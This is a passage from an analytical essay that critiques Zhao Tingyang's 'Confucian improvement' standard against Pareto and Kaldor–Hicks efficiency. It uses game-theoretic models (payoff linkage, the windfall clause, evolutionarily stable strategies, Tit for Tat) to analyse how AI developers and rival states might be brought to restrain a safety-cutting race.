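Zhao says his standard is also better than Kaldor–Hicks efficiency, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. They do not have to pay. Suppose A and B have 3 each, and that they can transfer payoffs between them like money. Here is how four possible changes fare:

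| New outcome | Pareto improvement? | Confucian improvement? | Passes Kaldor–Hicks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | Yes | No | Yes |
| (4, 4) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (9, 3.1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (6, 2) | No | No | Yes |

In the last row, A gains 3 and B loses 1. A could pay B 2, which would leave them with 4 each. If A does pay, the change and the payment together are a Confucian improvement. If A keeps the money, B is worse off. Zhao has a good case here against Kaldor–Hicks, which counts the change as an improvement whether or not A pays.

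His case against Pareto is weaker. The 2009 article claims that harmony brings about "a much better social situation" than Pareto's standard, unless the two coincide. But A can turn (5, 3) into a Confucian improvement by giving B a hundredth of a point, which makes it (4.99, 3.01). It is hard to believe that the second outcome is much better than the first. When the parties can divide a gain, the difference between the two standards can be as small as we like. The difference is larger when they can't, for instance when A gains national prestige.

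Governments have sometimes paid the compensation. Yao Yang (2015), in *Pareto Improvement as a Principle of Distributive Justice*, describes how Taiwan's government bought land from landlords and distributed it to farmers with little or none. The landlords received bonds in public enterprises, and the interest replaced their rents. Farmers who own their land have more reason to work it well, so there was more output to share. This was a Confucian improvement if the bonds were worth more to the landlords than the rents had been, but not if they were worth slightly less, although the farmers' lives would have improved just as much either way.

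### Unjust starting points

Pfannkuche objected that a Pareto improvement cannot be a standard of justice, because even slavery can have Pareto improvements. Requiring that everyone gains, as Confucian improvement does, does not solve this problem. Suppose a master has 9 and his slave has 1. If the master provides better food and the slave works harder, they move to (10, 2), which is a Confucian improvement. Suppose also that freeing the slave and giving him some land would lead to (6, 6). The master would lose 3, so abolition is not a Confucian improvement. The slave would gain 5, so abolition does pass the Kaldor–Hicks test, which gives the better result here even though Zhao considers it the inferior standard.

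Compensating the master would make abolition acceptable by Zhao's standard, but it would be strange for the freed slave to be the one who pays. If he pays his former master 4, they end up at (10, 2), the same payoffs as after the extra food. France made a similar demand in 1825, when it told Haiti, whose people had freed themselves, to pay 150 million francs to compensate the former colonists.

Even if the slave's 1 already reflects his lack of freedom, the master can raise it to 2 without freeing him. A measure of the slave's welfare should still include his freedom. Yao Yang recalls that the economic historian Robert Fogel found slaves in the American South to be better nourished than free workers in the North, checked his data for another three years, and still concluded that slavery was evil. A measure based on food would not have shown that evil.

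Zhao conceded to Pfannkuche that a gain for everyone may not produce a fully just society, but he maintained that Confucian improvement was better than the alternatives. He guessed that Pfannkuche was thinking of equality, and complained that philosophers have attached so many conflicting demands to that concept that none of them can be met. But the slavery objection is mainly about one person owning another, rather than about equality. Slavery would be wrong even if the master lived as modestly as the slave and both had 3. A standard based only on gains from the present position cannot account for this.

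Pfannkuche also mentioned a capitalist who achieves his own goals by giving other people jobs and incomes. Pfannkuche is right that this does not make a capitalist society just, but the example is a weaker objection. A new job can benefit both employer and worker whatever we think of the wider system. Zhao could accept this if he offered his standard only as a way of judging changes. That position is harder for him to take because he brought the standard into his book's account of justice and claimed in 2008 that it produces just results.

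Zhao's best defence is his theory of rights, under which anyone who violates a right of others loses the corresponding right. A master who denies someone else's freedom could then hardly demand compensation for giving it back. Slavery would be ruled out before anyone compared gains. But the theory of rights would be ruling it out, rather than Confucian improvement, and Zhao would need to say which other starting points the theory excludes.

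Luise Müller asked Zhao how to define an advantage and what baseline to measure it from. Zhao answered with his argument from coexistence, which does not specify a baseline. The choice matters in the race game. Suppose A is already racing while B holds back, so that the payoffs are (4, 0). A return to joint restraint would lower A's payoff by 1 point, so it is not an improvement by Zhao's standard if we measure from the current position. If we measure from joint restraint instead, A gained its lead by making B worse off and has no claim to keep it. A leading developer will prefer to use the current position as the baseline.

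Yao Xuanmin (2012) is suspicious of talk of cooperation for a similar reason. In *Whose "Cooperation"? What Kind of "Desirable"?*, a review of an earlier book by Zhao, he argues that people already in a strong position tend to favour such talk because it mainly benefits them and they decide what counts as good cooperation. This is too cynical as a general claim, because weak parties often ask for cooperation too. But it is a reasonable warning about baselines, since the stronger party can often choose the point in time from which gains and losses are measured.

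### Unequal gains

Stefan Gosepath agreed with Zhao that the Pareto standard is too weak and that Confucian improvement is better. But he pointed out that Confucian improvement has a similar defect, because it doesn't require people to gain equally or to end up equally well off. In the change from (3, 3) to (9, 3.1), A gains sixty times as much as B. After ten changes of this size, A has 63 and B has 4, and every step was a Confucian improvement.

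The standard also doesn't determine which of two improvements to choose. From (3, 3), A would prefer to move to (9, 3.1) and B would prefer (4, 4), and both moves qualify. But once the parties are at (9, 3.1), moving to (4, 4) no longer counts as an improvement, because A would lose 5. Once they are at (4, 4), moving to (9, 3.1) doesn't count either, because B would lose 0.9. Whoever gets their proposal accepted first can therefore use the standard to defend the result. Yao Yang finds the same difficulty when he applies the Pareto principle to values such as equality and efficiency instead of to persons. In his model, a farming society can make one improvement after another and end up close to serfdom. He relies on open public discussion to steer it away from that outcome, and he admits that a society already in that position may have no improvement available until its technology changes.

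Gosepath also worried about domination. If one member of a group is strong enough to rule the others for a long time, it may be rational for that member to keep ruling. The others may submit for small benefits, especially if an effective ideology makes the arrangement look fair. Such a ruler could meet Zhao's standard indefinitely by making his subjects slightly better off each year.

Zhao replied that Confucian improvement benefits everyone but was never meant to make everyone equally well off. He said that complete equality in everything might lead to the "heat death" of civilization, and he compared the passion for equality to a sweet poison. He hopes, more modestly, that Confucian improvement might avoid some problems that individualism causes, including the prisoner's dilemma, free riding (benefiting from what others contribute without contributing) and the overuse of shared resources.

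This is a considerable retreat from the 2008 claim that everyone would be equally satisfied. It also answers a more extreme demand than Gosepath made, since one can think sixty to one is a bad split without believing in complete equality. A rule that each party must get at least a quarter of the total gain would exclude (9, 3.1), where B gets less than 2 per cent of it, and would still allow plenty of inequality. Zhao could add such a rule without risking heat death, but his theory does not already include one.

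### The veto and harmless gains

If a change is good only when everyone gains, any party that does not gain can object to it. This protects the weak, which is the standard's main attraction, but it also protects polluters and monopolists. The more parties there are, the less likely a change is to pass. Suppose a reform has a 95 per cent chance of benefiting each country, independently of the rest. With ten countries, the chance that all gain is about 60 per cent. With the 193 members of the United Nations, it is about one in 20,000.

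The winners could pay the losers, as in Taiwan, but a party that knows its agreement is essential can ask for much more than its loss. Economists speak of a "tragedy of the anticommons" when so many owners can block the use of something that hardly anybody gets to use it. Zhao told Gosepath that Confucian improvement might help to avoid this, but a rule that everyone must gain seems likely to cause it, because any party could block a change.

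His claim makes more sense if he has the 2009 formulation in mind. When X loses whatever Y loses, X has no reason to block a change that benefits Y, because he would be blocking his own gain. So the strong demand, if it could be met, would remove the motive for using the veto, but the standard leaves that motive in place when it is used as a test for single changes.

Another option is to let someone else decide whether a party gains. Zhao said in Berlin that it is almost impossible to get everyone's agreement, and he distinguishes what people need from what they want. An authority could then find that a reform benefits B even though B objects. This removes the veto, but B's protection then depends on how honest and well informed the authority is. B can bluff if it judges its own gains, but has hardly any protection if A judges them.

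The standard also wrongly excludes some gains that harm no one. In the stag hunt, a hunter left waiting alone for the stag can catch a hare instead, which moves the payoffs from (0, 3) to (3, 3). This is not a Confucian improvement, because his partner hasn't gained. Similarly, if a country found a cure for a hereditary disease that occurs only among its own people, it would be absurd to make the patients wait until foreigners had benefited too.

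Zhao may only mean that such changes should not be called Confucian improvements, which would be harmless. But "one improves only if all others improve" sounds like a condition on being allowed to improve, and it would do real damage if institutions adopted it as a rule. His own example, the coronavirus pandemic, fits his idea better. If a vaccine reduces transmission, each person who takes it makes others a little safer too. Unlike most illnesses, infectious diseases link people's fortunes without anyone having to arrange it.

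### Rivals who compare gains

So far the payoffs have counted everything each party cares about. Suppose now that they count only material gains, such as wealth or technical capability, and that each party also cares how it is doing compared with the other. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states often turn down agreements that would benefit them because a partner would benefit more. He expressed this in a formula. If a state gets V and its partner gets W, the state values the outcome at

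V − k(W − V),

where k measures how much it minds a gap. When k is 0, it cares only about its own gains.

At (3, 3) there is no gap, so B values the outcome at 3. B values (9, 3.1) at 3.1 − 5.9k, which is less than 3 if k is greater than about 0.017, so even a very slight dislike of falling behind makes B refuse. At (4, 4) there is still no gap, so B accepts whatever k is. B values (5, 3) at 3 − 2k, so A's gain, which looked harmless, is now a loss for B.

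In general, if B gains v and A gains w, B's valuation changes by (1 + k)v − kw, so B is better off only if its gain is more than k/(1 + k) times A's. When k is 1, B must gain more than half as much as A, and if A has the same k, A must gain more than half as much as B. The larger k is, the closer to equal the gains have to be. Oddly, this supplies some of the equality that Gosepath found missing, since suspicious rivals will accept only fairly even bargains. But they will also have fewer bargains to choose from. If each side cares only about its lead, they will have none, because any change that improves one side's lead worsens the other's position by the same amount.

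The villagers in Zhao's story, who did not mind who benefited more, had a k of 0. They had no reason to fear that a neighbour with a slightly better harvest would use it to conquer them. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that even states that do not care about relative gains for their own sake may fear that a partner will turn today's advantage into force tomorrow. He argued that this fear obstructs cooperation when the losses from fighting would be small enough to make it a real option. Suppose B thinks there is a probability q that A will use its new lead to take 2 points from B. Then (9, 3.1) is worth 3.1 − 2q to B, which is less than 3 if q is more than 5 per cent. Zhao could fairly say that in that case the agreement was never a Confucian improvement, because B expects to lose by it in the end. But then applying his standard requires first predicting what the stronger side will do with its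 strength.

AI makes this prediction hard. Suppose a leading and a lagging state are equally wealthy, but the leader has better models and can gain more from trade in AI technology. Dropping their restrictions on that trade takes their material payoffs from (3, 3) to (9, 3.1). The lagging state is slightly richer, but it may still be alarmed, because the leader could use its gains to build better cyberweapons, or to automate AI research and pull further ahead. A gain of 0.1 is also too small to be sure of if the lagging state's estimate could be wrong by half a point in either direction.

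The leader can likewise worry about losing its advantage. Suppose it starts at 5 and its rival at 3, and a sale of advanced chips would take them to 5.1 and 5. Both gain, so the sale is a Confucian improvement in material terms, but the leader's advantage shrinks from 2 points to 0.1. A government that believes its security depends on that advantage will block the sale.

Also in 1991, Duncan Snidal showed that relative gains hinder cooperation most when there are only two states, and matter much less as the number grows. With many states, a partner's larger gain is less of a threat, and a state that refuses to cooperate may fall behind all those that do. This is encouraging for trade or climate policy, but less so for advanced AI as long as the United States and China regard each other as the only rival that matters.

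The leader could try to make the bargain more even by paying its rival 2.9 out of its gain of 6. This would turn (9, 3.1) into (6.1, 6), which the lagging state would accept unless its k were 30 or more. A payment can work if the lagging state is worried about a gap in wealth. If it is afraid of what the leader's models can do, the payment will not make those models less capable.

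## Sharing gains and losses: how the Confucian condition changes a game

A bargain can be made more even by paying the lagging side afterwards, but Zhao's 2009 article suggests a more thorough way, which is to link the two sides' gains and losses before either chooses. Zhao contrasts fair play with "harmonious play". He thinks fair play can hide an injustice because the players may never have agreed to the game's goals and rules, and people also want to be able to choose a better game. His condition that each side gains when the other gains and loses when the other loses is therefore best read as a description of a game, not as advice on how to play one. We can then ask how far the race game is from meeting this condition, and how much has to change before the developers stop racing.

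### Linking the payoffs

Suppose the two developers agree in advance that each will hand over a share *a* of whatever it gets to the other. Each then ends up with

(1 − a) × its own payoff + a × the other's payoff.

This is a *payoff linkage*, an arrangement that gives each party a share in the other's gains and losses. The table shows the race game with three different shares, listing A's payoff first.

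| Outcome | No sharing | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only B races | 0, 4 | 1.2, 2.8 | 2, 2 |
| Only A races | 4, 0 | 2.8, 1.2 | 2, 2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If B chooses restraint, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 − 4a from racing. If B races, A gets 4a from restraint and 1 from racing. Restraint is better in both cases when a is more than 1/4, so above that value it is the dominant strategy for both developers.

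When one developer races, it gains 1 and its rival loses 3. With a linkage, the racer keeps only (1 − a) of the gain and bears a share a of the harm, so racing leaves it worse off when 3a is greater than 1 − a, which means when a is above 25 per cent. In general, if racing brings a gain of g and does harm of h, the share has to be more than g/(g + h). The more harm racing does, the less the developers need to share. If the rival lost 9 instead of 3, any share above 10 per cent would be enough.

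Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, obtained the same result for a game with these payoffs: each player can keep at most three quarters of its own reward if cooperation is to be dominant. They distinguish their method from altruism. A player promises away part of its reward because the promise changes what the other player will do, and both end up with 3 instead of 1 without having to become kinder. One reading of relational rationality requires a developer to value trust for its own sake, whereas a linkage requires only a contract that both sides keep.

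### More than cooperation needs

When a is 1/2, both developers get the same in every outcome: 3 if both restrain, 2 if one races and 1 if both do. Nothing can help or hurt one without doing the same to the other, so the game meets Zhao's condition in full. But any share above a quarter is enough to stop the developers racing. With a share of 0.3, they agree on which outcome is better in five of the six pairs, compared with one in the original game. They disagree only about which of them should race alone, and neither wants to race at that share.

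The 2009 definition also requires that promoting the other's fulfilment be each player's dominant strategy. In the race game, this holds when the share is a quarter or more. The demand that the two sides always rise and fall together requires a share of a half, which is more than cooperation needs.

Rising and falling together also does not make the two sides equal. The developers could pool everything and agree that A takes 80 per cent. If both restrained, A would get 4.8 and B 1.2. If both raced, A would get 1.6 and B 0.4. Their interests would coincide perfectly, and B's 1.2 from mutual restraint would still be slightly better than the 1 it gets from mutual racing without a contract. Stefan Gosepath's complaint that Confucian improvement permits very unequal gains therefore applies to the strong version too.

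One reason to share more than the bare minimum is that rivals may compare their gains. Suppose again that the payoffs are material and that each side minds a gap between them to a degree k. Restraint is then dominant if a is more than (1 + 4k)/(4 + 8k). This threshold is a quarter when k is 0 and about 42 per cent when k is 1. It approaches a half as k grows, because equal sharing leaves no gap. So Zhao's full condition suits rivals who care almost only about their relative position, and a smaller share is enough for everyone else.

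The other reason is that a developer may hope to avoid paying. If each developer expects to avoid paying half the time, a promised share of 50 per cent has the same effect as one of 25 per cent, which is only just too little. A promised share of 30 per cent fails if the chance of avoiding payment is more than one in six.

Restraint can also come in degrees. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the calculation to games that unfold over time, and includes an example in which players choose how much to contribute. They contribute nothing when they keep most of their own reward, something when they keep less, and everything only when they keep less still. Safety work may be similar, with a little sharing being enough to motivate inexpensive precautions and more being needed for expensive ones.

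The number of parties makes a bigger difference. If the harm from one racer is spread evenly over all the others, then under the formula that Willis and colleagues give, each of n players can keep at most 3/(n + 2) of its own payoff. Three players can keep 60 per cent each, and ten can keep 25 per cent. If all 193 members of the United Nations were in such a game, each could keep about 1.5 per cent, compared with about 0.5 per cent under equal sharing, and no government would sign such an agreement. If each party's conduct affects only one other, each can keep three quarters of its payoff, however many parties there are, as long as it gives the remaining quarter to the party whose conduct affects it. A world system that pooled everything would therefore make parties give up far more than they need to in order to settle disputes between neighbours.

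### The stag hunt with equal sharing

Even equal sharing does not guarantee cooperation in the stag hunt. If both hunters make the same choice, sharing leaves their payoffs unchanged. If only one hunts the stag, they split the other's hare and get 1.5 each. A hunter who expects his partner to hunt the stag should do the same (4 against 1.5), and one who expects his partner to hunt a hare should also hunt a hare (3 against 1.5). Both "all stag" and "all hare" are still equilibria, although the hunters now have identical interests.

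Sharing makes the good equilibrium easier to reach. Without it, a hunter has to be more than 75 per cent sure of his partner before he will hunt the stag, but with equal sharing the threshold falls to 37.5 per cent. This is because he gets half of his partner's hares if his partner deserts, and gives up half of his own if he deserts. Two hunters who are 70 per cent sure of each other will now catch the stag, though two who are only 30 per cent sure will still settle for hares.

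Players who share equally want the largest possible total, and the two games differ in whether one player can raise it alone. In the race game, one developer's restraint raises the total whatever the other does, from 2 to 4 or from 4 to 6. In the stag hunt, a hunter who gives up hares on his own lowers the total from 6 to 3. In Willis and colleagues' version of the stag hunt, two hunters who both choose hares get only 1 each, so a lone stag hunter raises the total from 2 to 3. Sharing a little over a third of their payoffs is then enough to make hunting the stag dominant.

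AI races could be of either kind. If each careful developer makes an accident less likely, restraint helps even when only one side practises it, and sharing can secure it. If a single reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster, a developer that is careful alone loses out without preventing the disaster. Even with sharing, each developer's choice then depends on what the other does.

The game theorists Aumann and Sorin (1989) studied this problem in its purest form in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*. They say that a game has *common interests* if one outcome is better for both players than every other outcome, and *common payoffs* if the two players get the same as each other in every outcome. The stag hunt has common interests from the start. The race game has them when the developers share more than a quarter, and it has common payoffs when they share half. Aumann and Sorin's simplest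 example gives both players 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B and 0 if their choices differ. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, even though both players would get more if they both chose A, and it remains an equilibrium however often they play.

Aumann and Sorin did find conditions under which two players with common interests must end up close to the best outcome. The players must repeat the game many times, and each must think there is a small chance that the other is following a fixed rule instead of reasoning. These rules can look back over only a limited number of rounds, and the possible rules must include every rule of the type "always make the same choice". The result covers only equilibria in which the players do not randomize.

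The hunt illustrates the idea of the proof. If both hunters are stuck on hares, A can go after the stag every morning, whatever B does. B eventually concludes that A will always be there, and joins him. With equal sharing, A loses 1.5 each morning he hunts the stag alone, and each successful morning afterwards brings him 1 more than hares would. If it takes three mornings to convince B, A has recovered his losses after five good ones. But B must be willing to experiment. The proof needs short memories because B may stick with hares if he thinks A might punish one wrong move for ever. "People must be willing to forget past grievances," Aumann and Sorin write. The United States and China have many past grievances, and a race for a decisive lead in AI may happen only once.

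### Müller's question and Zhao's reply

Luise Müller's questions in Berlin about central power and altruism were part of a larger question about how cooperation based on Confucian improvement would arise and stay stable. She suggested, as a third possibility, that people could gradually converge on relational rationality without force or altruism. She also wondered whether central control might come first and altruism grow out of it later.

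Zhao accepted none of the three. He said that stable rules have come either from customs that matured by themselves or from the orders of a strong authority. He distrusted authority because it can turn into dictatorship, but he also expected little from spontaneous convergence through markets or votes, because he thought a selfish crowd was as dangerous as a selfish ruler. He considered altruists too rare, so he put his hopes in institutions, but Zhao and colleagues record his admission that he had no practical strategy to offer. He said he was lucky to be an armchair philosopher, because a politician who had to build a good society would be worried to death. He suspected that social change is harder to predict than earthquakes or epidemics.

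Zhao deserves credit for saying this, but it leaves Müller's question open. The institutions he hopes for need a source, and he has just rejected the three she suggested. It would be unfair to demand a complete answer, since Aumann and Sorin needed a long list of conditions to get one for two players who want the same thing. But Zhao could have given a better answer for the race game.

Suppose A and B draw up a contract to share 40 per cent of their payoffs. It takes effect only if both sign, so a developer that signs alone loses nothing. If both sign, both show restraint and each gets 3 instead of 1. Each has a selfish reason to sign, so the agreement can arise without altruism and without anyone imposing it. Someone must still have the power to collect what is owed, but that is easier than policing the race itself. Willis and colleagues point out that promises to transfer rewards can be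 easier to specify and enforce than promises to act in a particular way. A court can check a payment more easily than it can check whether a laboratory has tested a model properly. Two companies in the same country have a court that can do this, but the United States and China do not.

The developers also have to sign the contract early enough. A developer that is confident of getting a payoff of 4 while its rival holds back would give up a point by signing. It has the most reason to sign when it expects both sides to race.

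### What could tie rivals together, and what it costs

Companies could link their gains and losses by owning shares in each other, pooling the revenue from a joint product, or agreeing on transfers that depend on how well each does. For states, a treaty could give each side a share in the benefits of the other's AI. Willis and colleagues add that computer programs could carry out some of these commitments automatically. Their method assumes, however, that both sides value what they share equally, as they might with money. A state also cannot transfer part of its prestige or sense of security to a rival the way it can share revenue.

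Shared investors already link the companies to some extent. Anyone with money in an index fund probably owns a little of both Google and Microsoft, and doesn't benefit when one harms the other by more than it gains. But managers run the companies, and their rewards usually depend on their own company's success. Stronger links would conflict with competition law, because companies that share profits have less reason to compete on price.

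Sharing also weakens each side's incentive to produce, which is sometimes the purpose. Willis and colleagues describe villagers who are cutting down a shared forest too quickly. If each villager has to give part of his wood to the others, he gains less from felling another tree and more from the trees his neighbours will be able to fell later. A weaker incentive to rush out the next model would be similarly welcome among AI developers, but the same contract also weakens the incentive to do useful work.

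Suppose a developer could earn 10 from a safe medical product that takes effort worth 6. Without sharing, it would gain 4 and go ahead. If it had to share half its revenue, it would keep 5, lose 1 overall and drop the product. In this example, a share between 25 and 40 per cent would stop the race and keep the medical product, while Zhao's half would stop both.

This would not happen if the developers shared the cost of 6 as well, and Zhao's condition does cover losses. But effort is hard to observe, and a developer that could bill its rival for effort would be tempted to exaggerate. In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström showed that when a team divides its whole output among its members, and nobody can verify how hard each of them works, there is generally no way of dividing it that gets everyone to work as hard as would be best for the team. Each member bears the full cost of his own effort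 but gets only part of what it produces, so he is tempted to free ride. One of Holmström's remedies is to bring in an outsider who takes some of the output if the team falls short, which amounts to a small central power of the kind Müller asked about.

### The windfall clause and other plans to share AI profits

The best-known proposal for sharing the gains from AI is the *windfall clause* of 2020. A company that signs it promises to give away a large part of its profits if AI ever raises them to an extreme level, such as more than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Because the clause applies only to such extreme profits, it barely reduces the incentive for ordinary work and so avoids much of the free-riding problem.

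*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to a mathematical model in which developers can gain speed by cutting safety. How much they cut depends on their enmity, meaning how badly they want to stop a rival from winning. If the winner must donate half the prize to causes that both sides value as highly as profit, enmity falls by half, and a winner with the same lead chooses twice as much safety, up to the maximum. When no developer is clearly ahead, there is often a clause that guarantees full safety and leaves every firm better off on average. Firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. As in the contract above, the clause takes effect only if all the competitors sign.

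But the money goes to good causes, not to the rival, so it links the developers only if both care about those causes. Suppose each developer in the race game donates a share t of its payoff, and each donated point is worth v points to each of them. Racing gains the racer 1 point but lowers the total by 2, so restraint is dominant when t is more than 1/(1 + 2v). The developers must donate more than a third if a donated point is worth as much to them as a point of their own, and more than half if it is worth half as much. If they don't care about the causes, no donation is large enough.

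This is why it matters who chooses the causes. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an essay on an online forum, argues that in practice the winner's managers would choose them. Without the clause, a founder who owns 10 per cent of a company can spend 10 per cent of the profits as he likes. If the clause covers half the profits, he can spend 5 per cent on himself and direct 50 per cent to his favourite causes, which may include political ones. This makes him keener to win and more alarmed at the prospect of losing to a founder with opposite politics. The essay proposes that all companies name the same beneficiaries in advance. These could be the investors in every company trying to build human-level AI, which would link the rivals directly but would probably break antitrust law. A reader objected that the original proposal would pay the money into a trust outside the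 company's control. The author replied that, as far as they knew, no company had set one up.

The winner might also refuse to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall this large might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. They answer that firms have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit themselves, because all of them stand to gain from a safer race. That is true before the race, but it gives the winner no reason to pay afterwards.

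No major AI company had committed to a windfall clause by 2025, according to the resolution of *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus.

Interest in sharing AI profits, mostly with the public, grew quickly in 2026. OpenAI called in April for a public wealth fund, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company offered between 1 and 5 per cent of its equity to start one. In June, President Trump said he was interested in the government owning shares in leading AI companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make them hand over 50 per cent. In *美国版“AI全民红利”*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, Bao thought the bill had poor prospects in Congress and noted that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had warned about nationalization.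 *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Anthropic had pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund by October.

These plans may be good for the public, but a share of 5 per cent is far too small to change the race game. Even if both developers valued the cause as highly as their own profits, the share would have to be more than a third. Sanders's 50 per cent could be enough between two American companies, if each valued a dollar for the public more than half as much as a dollar of its own. It would not change the game with a Chinese rival, which would neither pay into the fund nor receive anything from it.

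## The imitation test and the rival who cannot be hurt

No fund or contract ties the United States and China together, but Zhao has another argument for restraint that requires neither. He thinks success at a rival's expense never lasts, because the rival will copy whatever produced it. He builds this idea into what he calls the imitation test. Its players start out selfish, so the argument does not assume that anyone already accepts relational rationality.

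### From copying to coexistence

In his essay for the Berggruen Institute, Zhao imagines players in Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, where there is no government and everyone looks after themselves. Each player watches the others and copies whatever works, so a new strategy soon stops giving its inventor an advantage. Eventually all the players have learned every available strategy and are, as Zhao puts it, "equally smart or equally stupid".

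He then considers how well each strategy works once everyone has adopted it. Hostility is self-defeating, because hostile players then meet only other hostile players. Zhao calls such strategies irrational. A strategy that puts coexistence first still benefits its users when others copy it, and he believes it is the only kind that provokes no retaliation. He concludes that tianxia is the best conception of "a stable evolutionary strategy", a term he takes from game theory.

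Zhao had already applied the test in 2008, requiring that nobody's interests suffer when everyone copies an act, to criticize the political scientist Alexander Wendt. Wendt distinguishes three "cultures" among states: a Hobbesian one of enemies, a Lockean one of competitors and a Kantian one of friends. Zhao thinks all three fail the test, since even a league of friends leaves out some states, which can then form their own league. In 2009 Zhao was more cautious, saying only that tianxia was likely to succeed under universal imitation "at least in theoretical situations".

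In the race game, the test sensibly favours restraint over racing. A developer that races alone gets 4, but if its rival copies it, both get 1. If both copy restraint, both get 3. However, Zhao's essay requires that a strategy continue to produce "positive rewards", and 1 is positive, so racing fails only when we compare it with the 3 that both could have had. In the stag hunt, each hunter gets 4 if everyone hunts stag and 3 if everyone hunts hare. Neither strategy harms anybody when everyone copies it, so the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

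The imitation test can also rule out reasonable choices. If everyone became a dentist, we would all starve, but this is no reason not to become a dentist. Zhao could answer that the dentist's real strategy is to do work that others need, which everyone can copy. The result then depends on how we describe the strategy, and people tend to describe their own strategies favourably.

### Racing can invade restraint

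The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy with George Price in 1973. Suppose that nearly everyone in a large population uses a strategy S, and a few newcomers try another strategy, T. S is evolutionarily stable if no such T can spread. Writing E(S, T) for what S earns against T, this means that for every alternative T, one of the following must be true:

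- E(S, S) is greater than E(T, S), so the newcomers do worse against the majority.
- E(S, S) equals E(T, S), but E(S, T) is greater than E(T, T), so the newcomers do as well against the majority but worse when they meet one another.

In biology, a strategy spreads when the animals that use it leave more offspring. Zhao's players copy successful strategies instead, but he can still borrow the term. Zhang's *The Concept of "Game" and Its Theoretical Roles in Evolutionary Game Theory* argues that biologists and social scientists use the same technical concept of a game when they apply the theory.

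Unconditional restraint is not evolutionarily stable in a race game played only once. Against a developer that restrains, restraint earns 3 and racing earns 4, so racers can spread. Racing is stable, because against a racer it earns 1 while restraint earns 0. A racer expects to earn 1 more than a restrained player, however many of the others race.

Copying therefore spreads racing. Imagine a large population in which 1 per cent race. In every round, each player looks at one other player, chosen at random, and adopts that player's strategy if it has a higher average payoff. After seven rounds about 72 per cent race, and after nine more than 99 per cent do. The population's average payoff falls from nearly 3 to nearly 1, but a player who goes back to restraint by then gets close to nothing.

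In the foreword to the German edition of his book, Zhao writes that game theory can show that hegemony is exposed to revenge in the long run and ends in a "tragedy of imitation". He is right that copying can end in tragedy in the AI race, but that does not restore cooperation. Walter Pfannkuche raised a similar problem at the Berlin debate. Zhao admits in the book that players reach a stable equilibrium once they have used up their clever strategies, so Pfannkuche pointed out that there can be stability without trust. In the race game, everybody races in the stable equilibrium.

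Zhao confuses two properties. A strategy passes the imitation test if it does well when everyone uses it. It is evolutionarily stable if, in addition, the few who try something else do worse than those who use it. In the race game, restraint has only the first property. Zhao's claim is more accurate for the stag hunt, where hunting the stag is stable. But hunting hares is also stable, and copying leads everyone to hunt the stag only if more than 75 per cent already do.

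Zhao's own account of Chinese history contains an example of such an invasion. Zhao and colleagues record him saying in Berlin that the first emperor of Qin meant to rebuild the tianxia system after conquering the other states. His minister Li Si persuaded him that a centralized state, though smaller than all under heaven, would give him more real power and would not break up into warring parts. The Qin dynasty fell within 15 years, as Zhao's remark about revenge would lead us to expect, but later dynasties kept the centralized empire, in one form or another, for two thousand years. If we go by what successful rulers copied, Li Si's advice did better than the Zhou system.

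### Strategies that can answer back

Restraint works much better if players meet repeatedly and can respond to what happened last time. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of a tournament in which 14 computer programs, and one that moved at random, played the prisoner's dilemma against each other for 200 rounds per match. The winner was Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, which cooperates at first and then does whatever its opponent did in the previous round. Axelrod held a second tournament with 62 entries, whose designers all knew how the first had ended. Tit for Tat won again, although it can never outscore its opponent in a single match.

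Axelrod also simulated a long series of tournaments in which programs that scored well became more common. This is close to Zhao's thought experiment, and some of the results support him. Some programs that exploited gullible opponents spread at first, then declined as their victims disappeared.

The payoffs of the race game show why Tit for Tat does so well. Suppose a contest lasts ten rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last. Two Tit for Tat players can expect 30 points each. Against Tit for Tat, a player who always races gets 4 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 13 on average, while the Tit for Tat player averages 9. Two constant racers average 10 each. If players meet at random, Tit for Tat earns more than constant racing when more than one player in 18 uses it.

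Even so, Tit for Tat is not evolutionarily stable. Among Tit for Tat players, someone who always restrains also gets 30, so unconditional restraint can become more common by chance. A constant racer gets 40 from each player who always restrains. Once players who always restrain make up more than about 63 per cent of the population, a racer earns more than anyone else and racing spreads again. In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that no pure strategy, a rule that leaves nothing to chance, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when the future matters enough.

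Tit for Tat handles accidents badly because one mistaken act of racing can set off a long series of reprisals. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 1992 that a more generous version, which sometimes forgives, can take over once Tit for Tat has driven out the exploiters. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered "extortionate" strategies, which let a player take the larger share of the gains from cooperation when the opponent simply adapts to get as much as possible. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed in 2013 that these strategies do not last in an evolving population, partly because extortioners do badly against each other. Extortion is therefore a good example of what Zhao means by a strategy that defeats itself when others copy it.

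But Zhao describes the rational strategy as the one that provokes no retaliation, while the strategies that hold off racers in these models retaliate themselves. Anyone defending restraint on evolutionary grounds should therefore defend conditional restraint, which works only if an exploited player can still retaliate in the next round.

### Kant's universal law and Roemer's equilibrium

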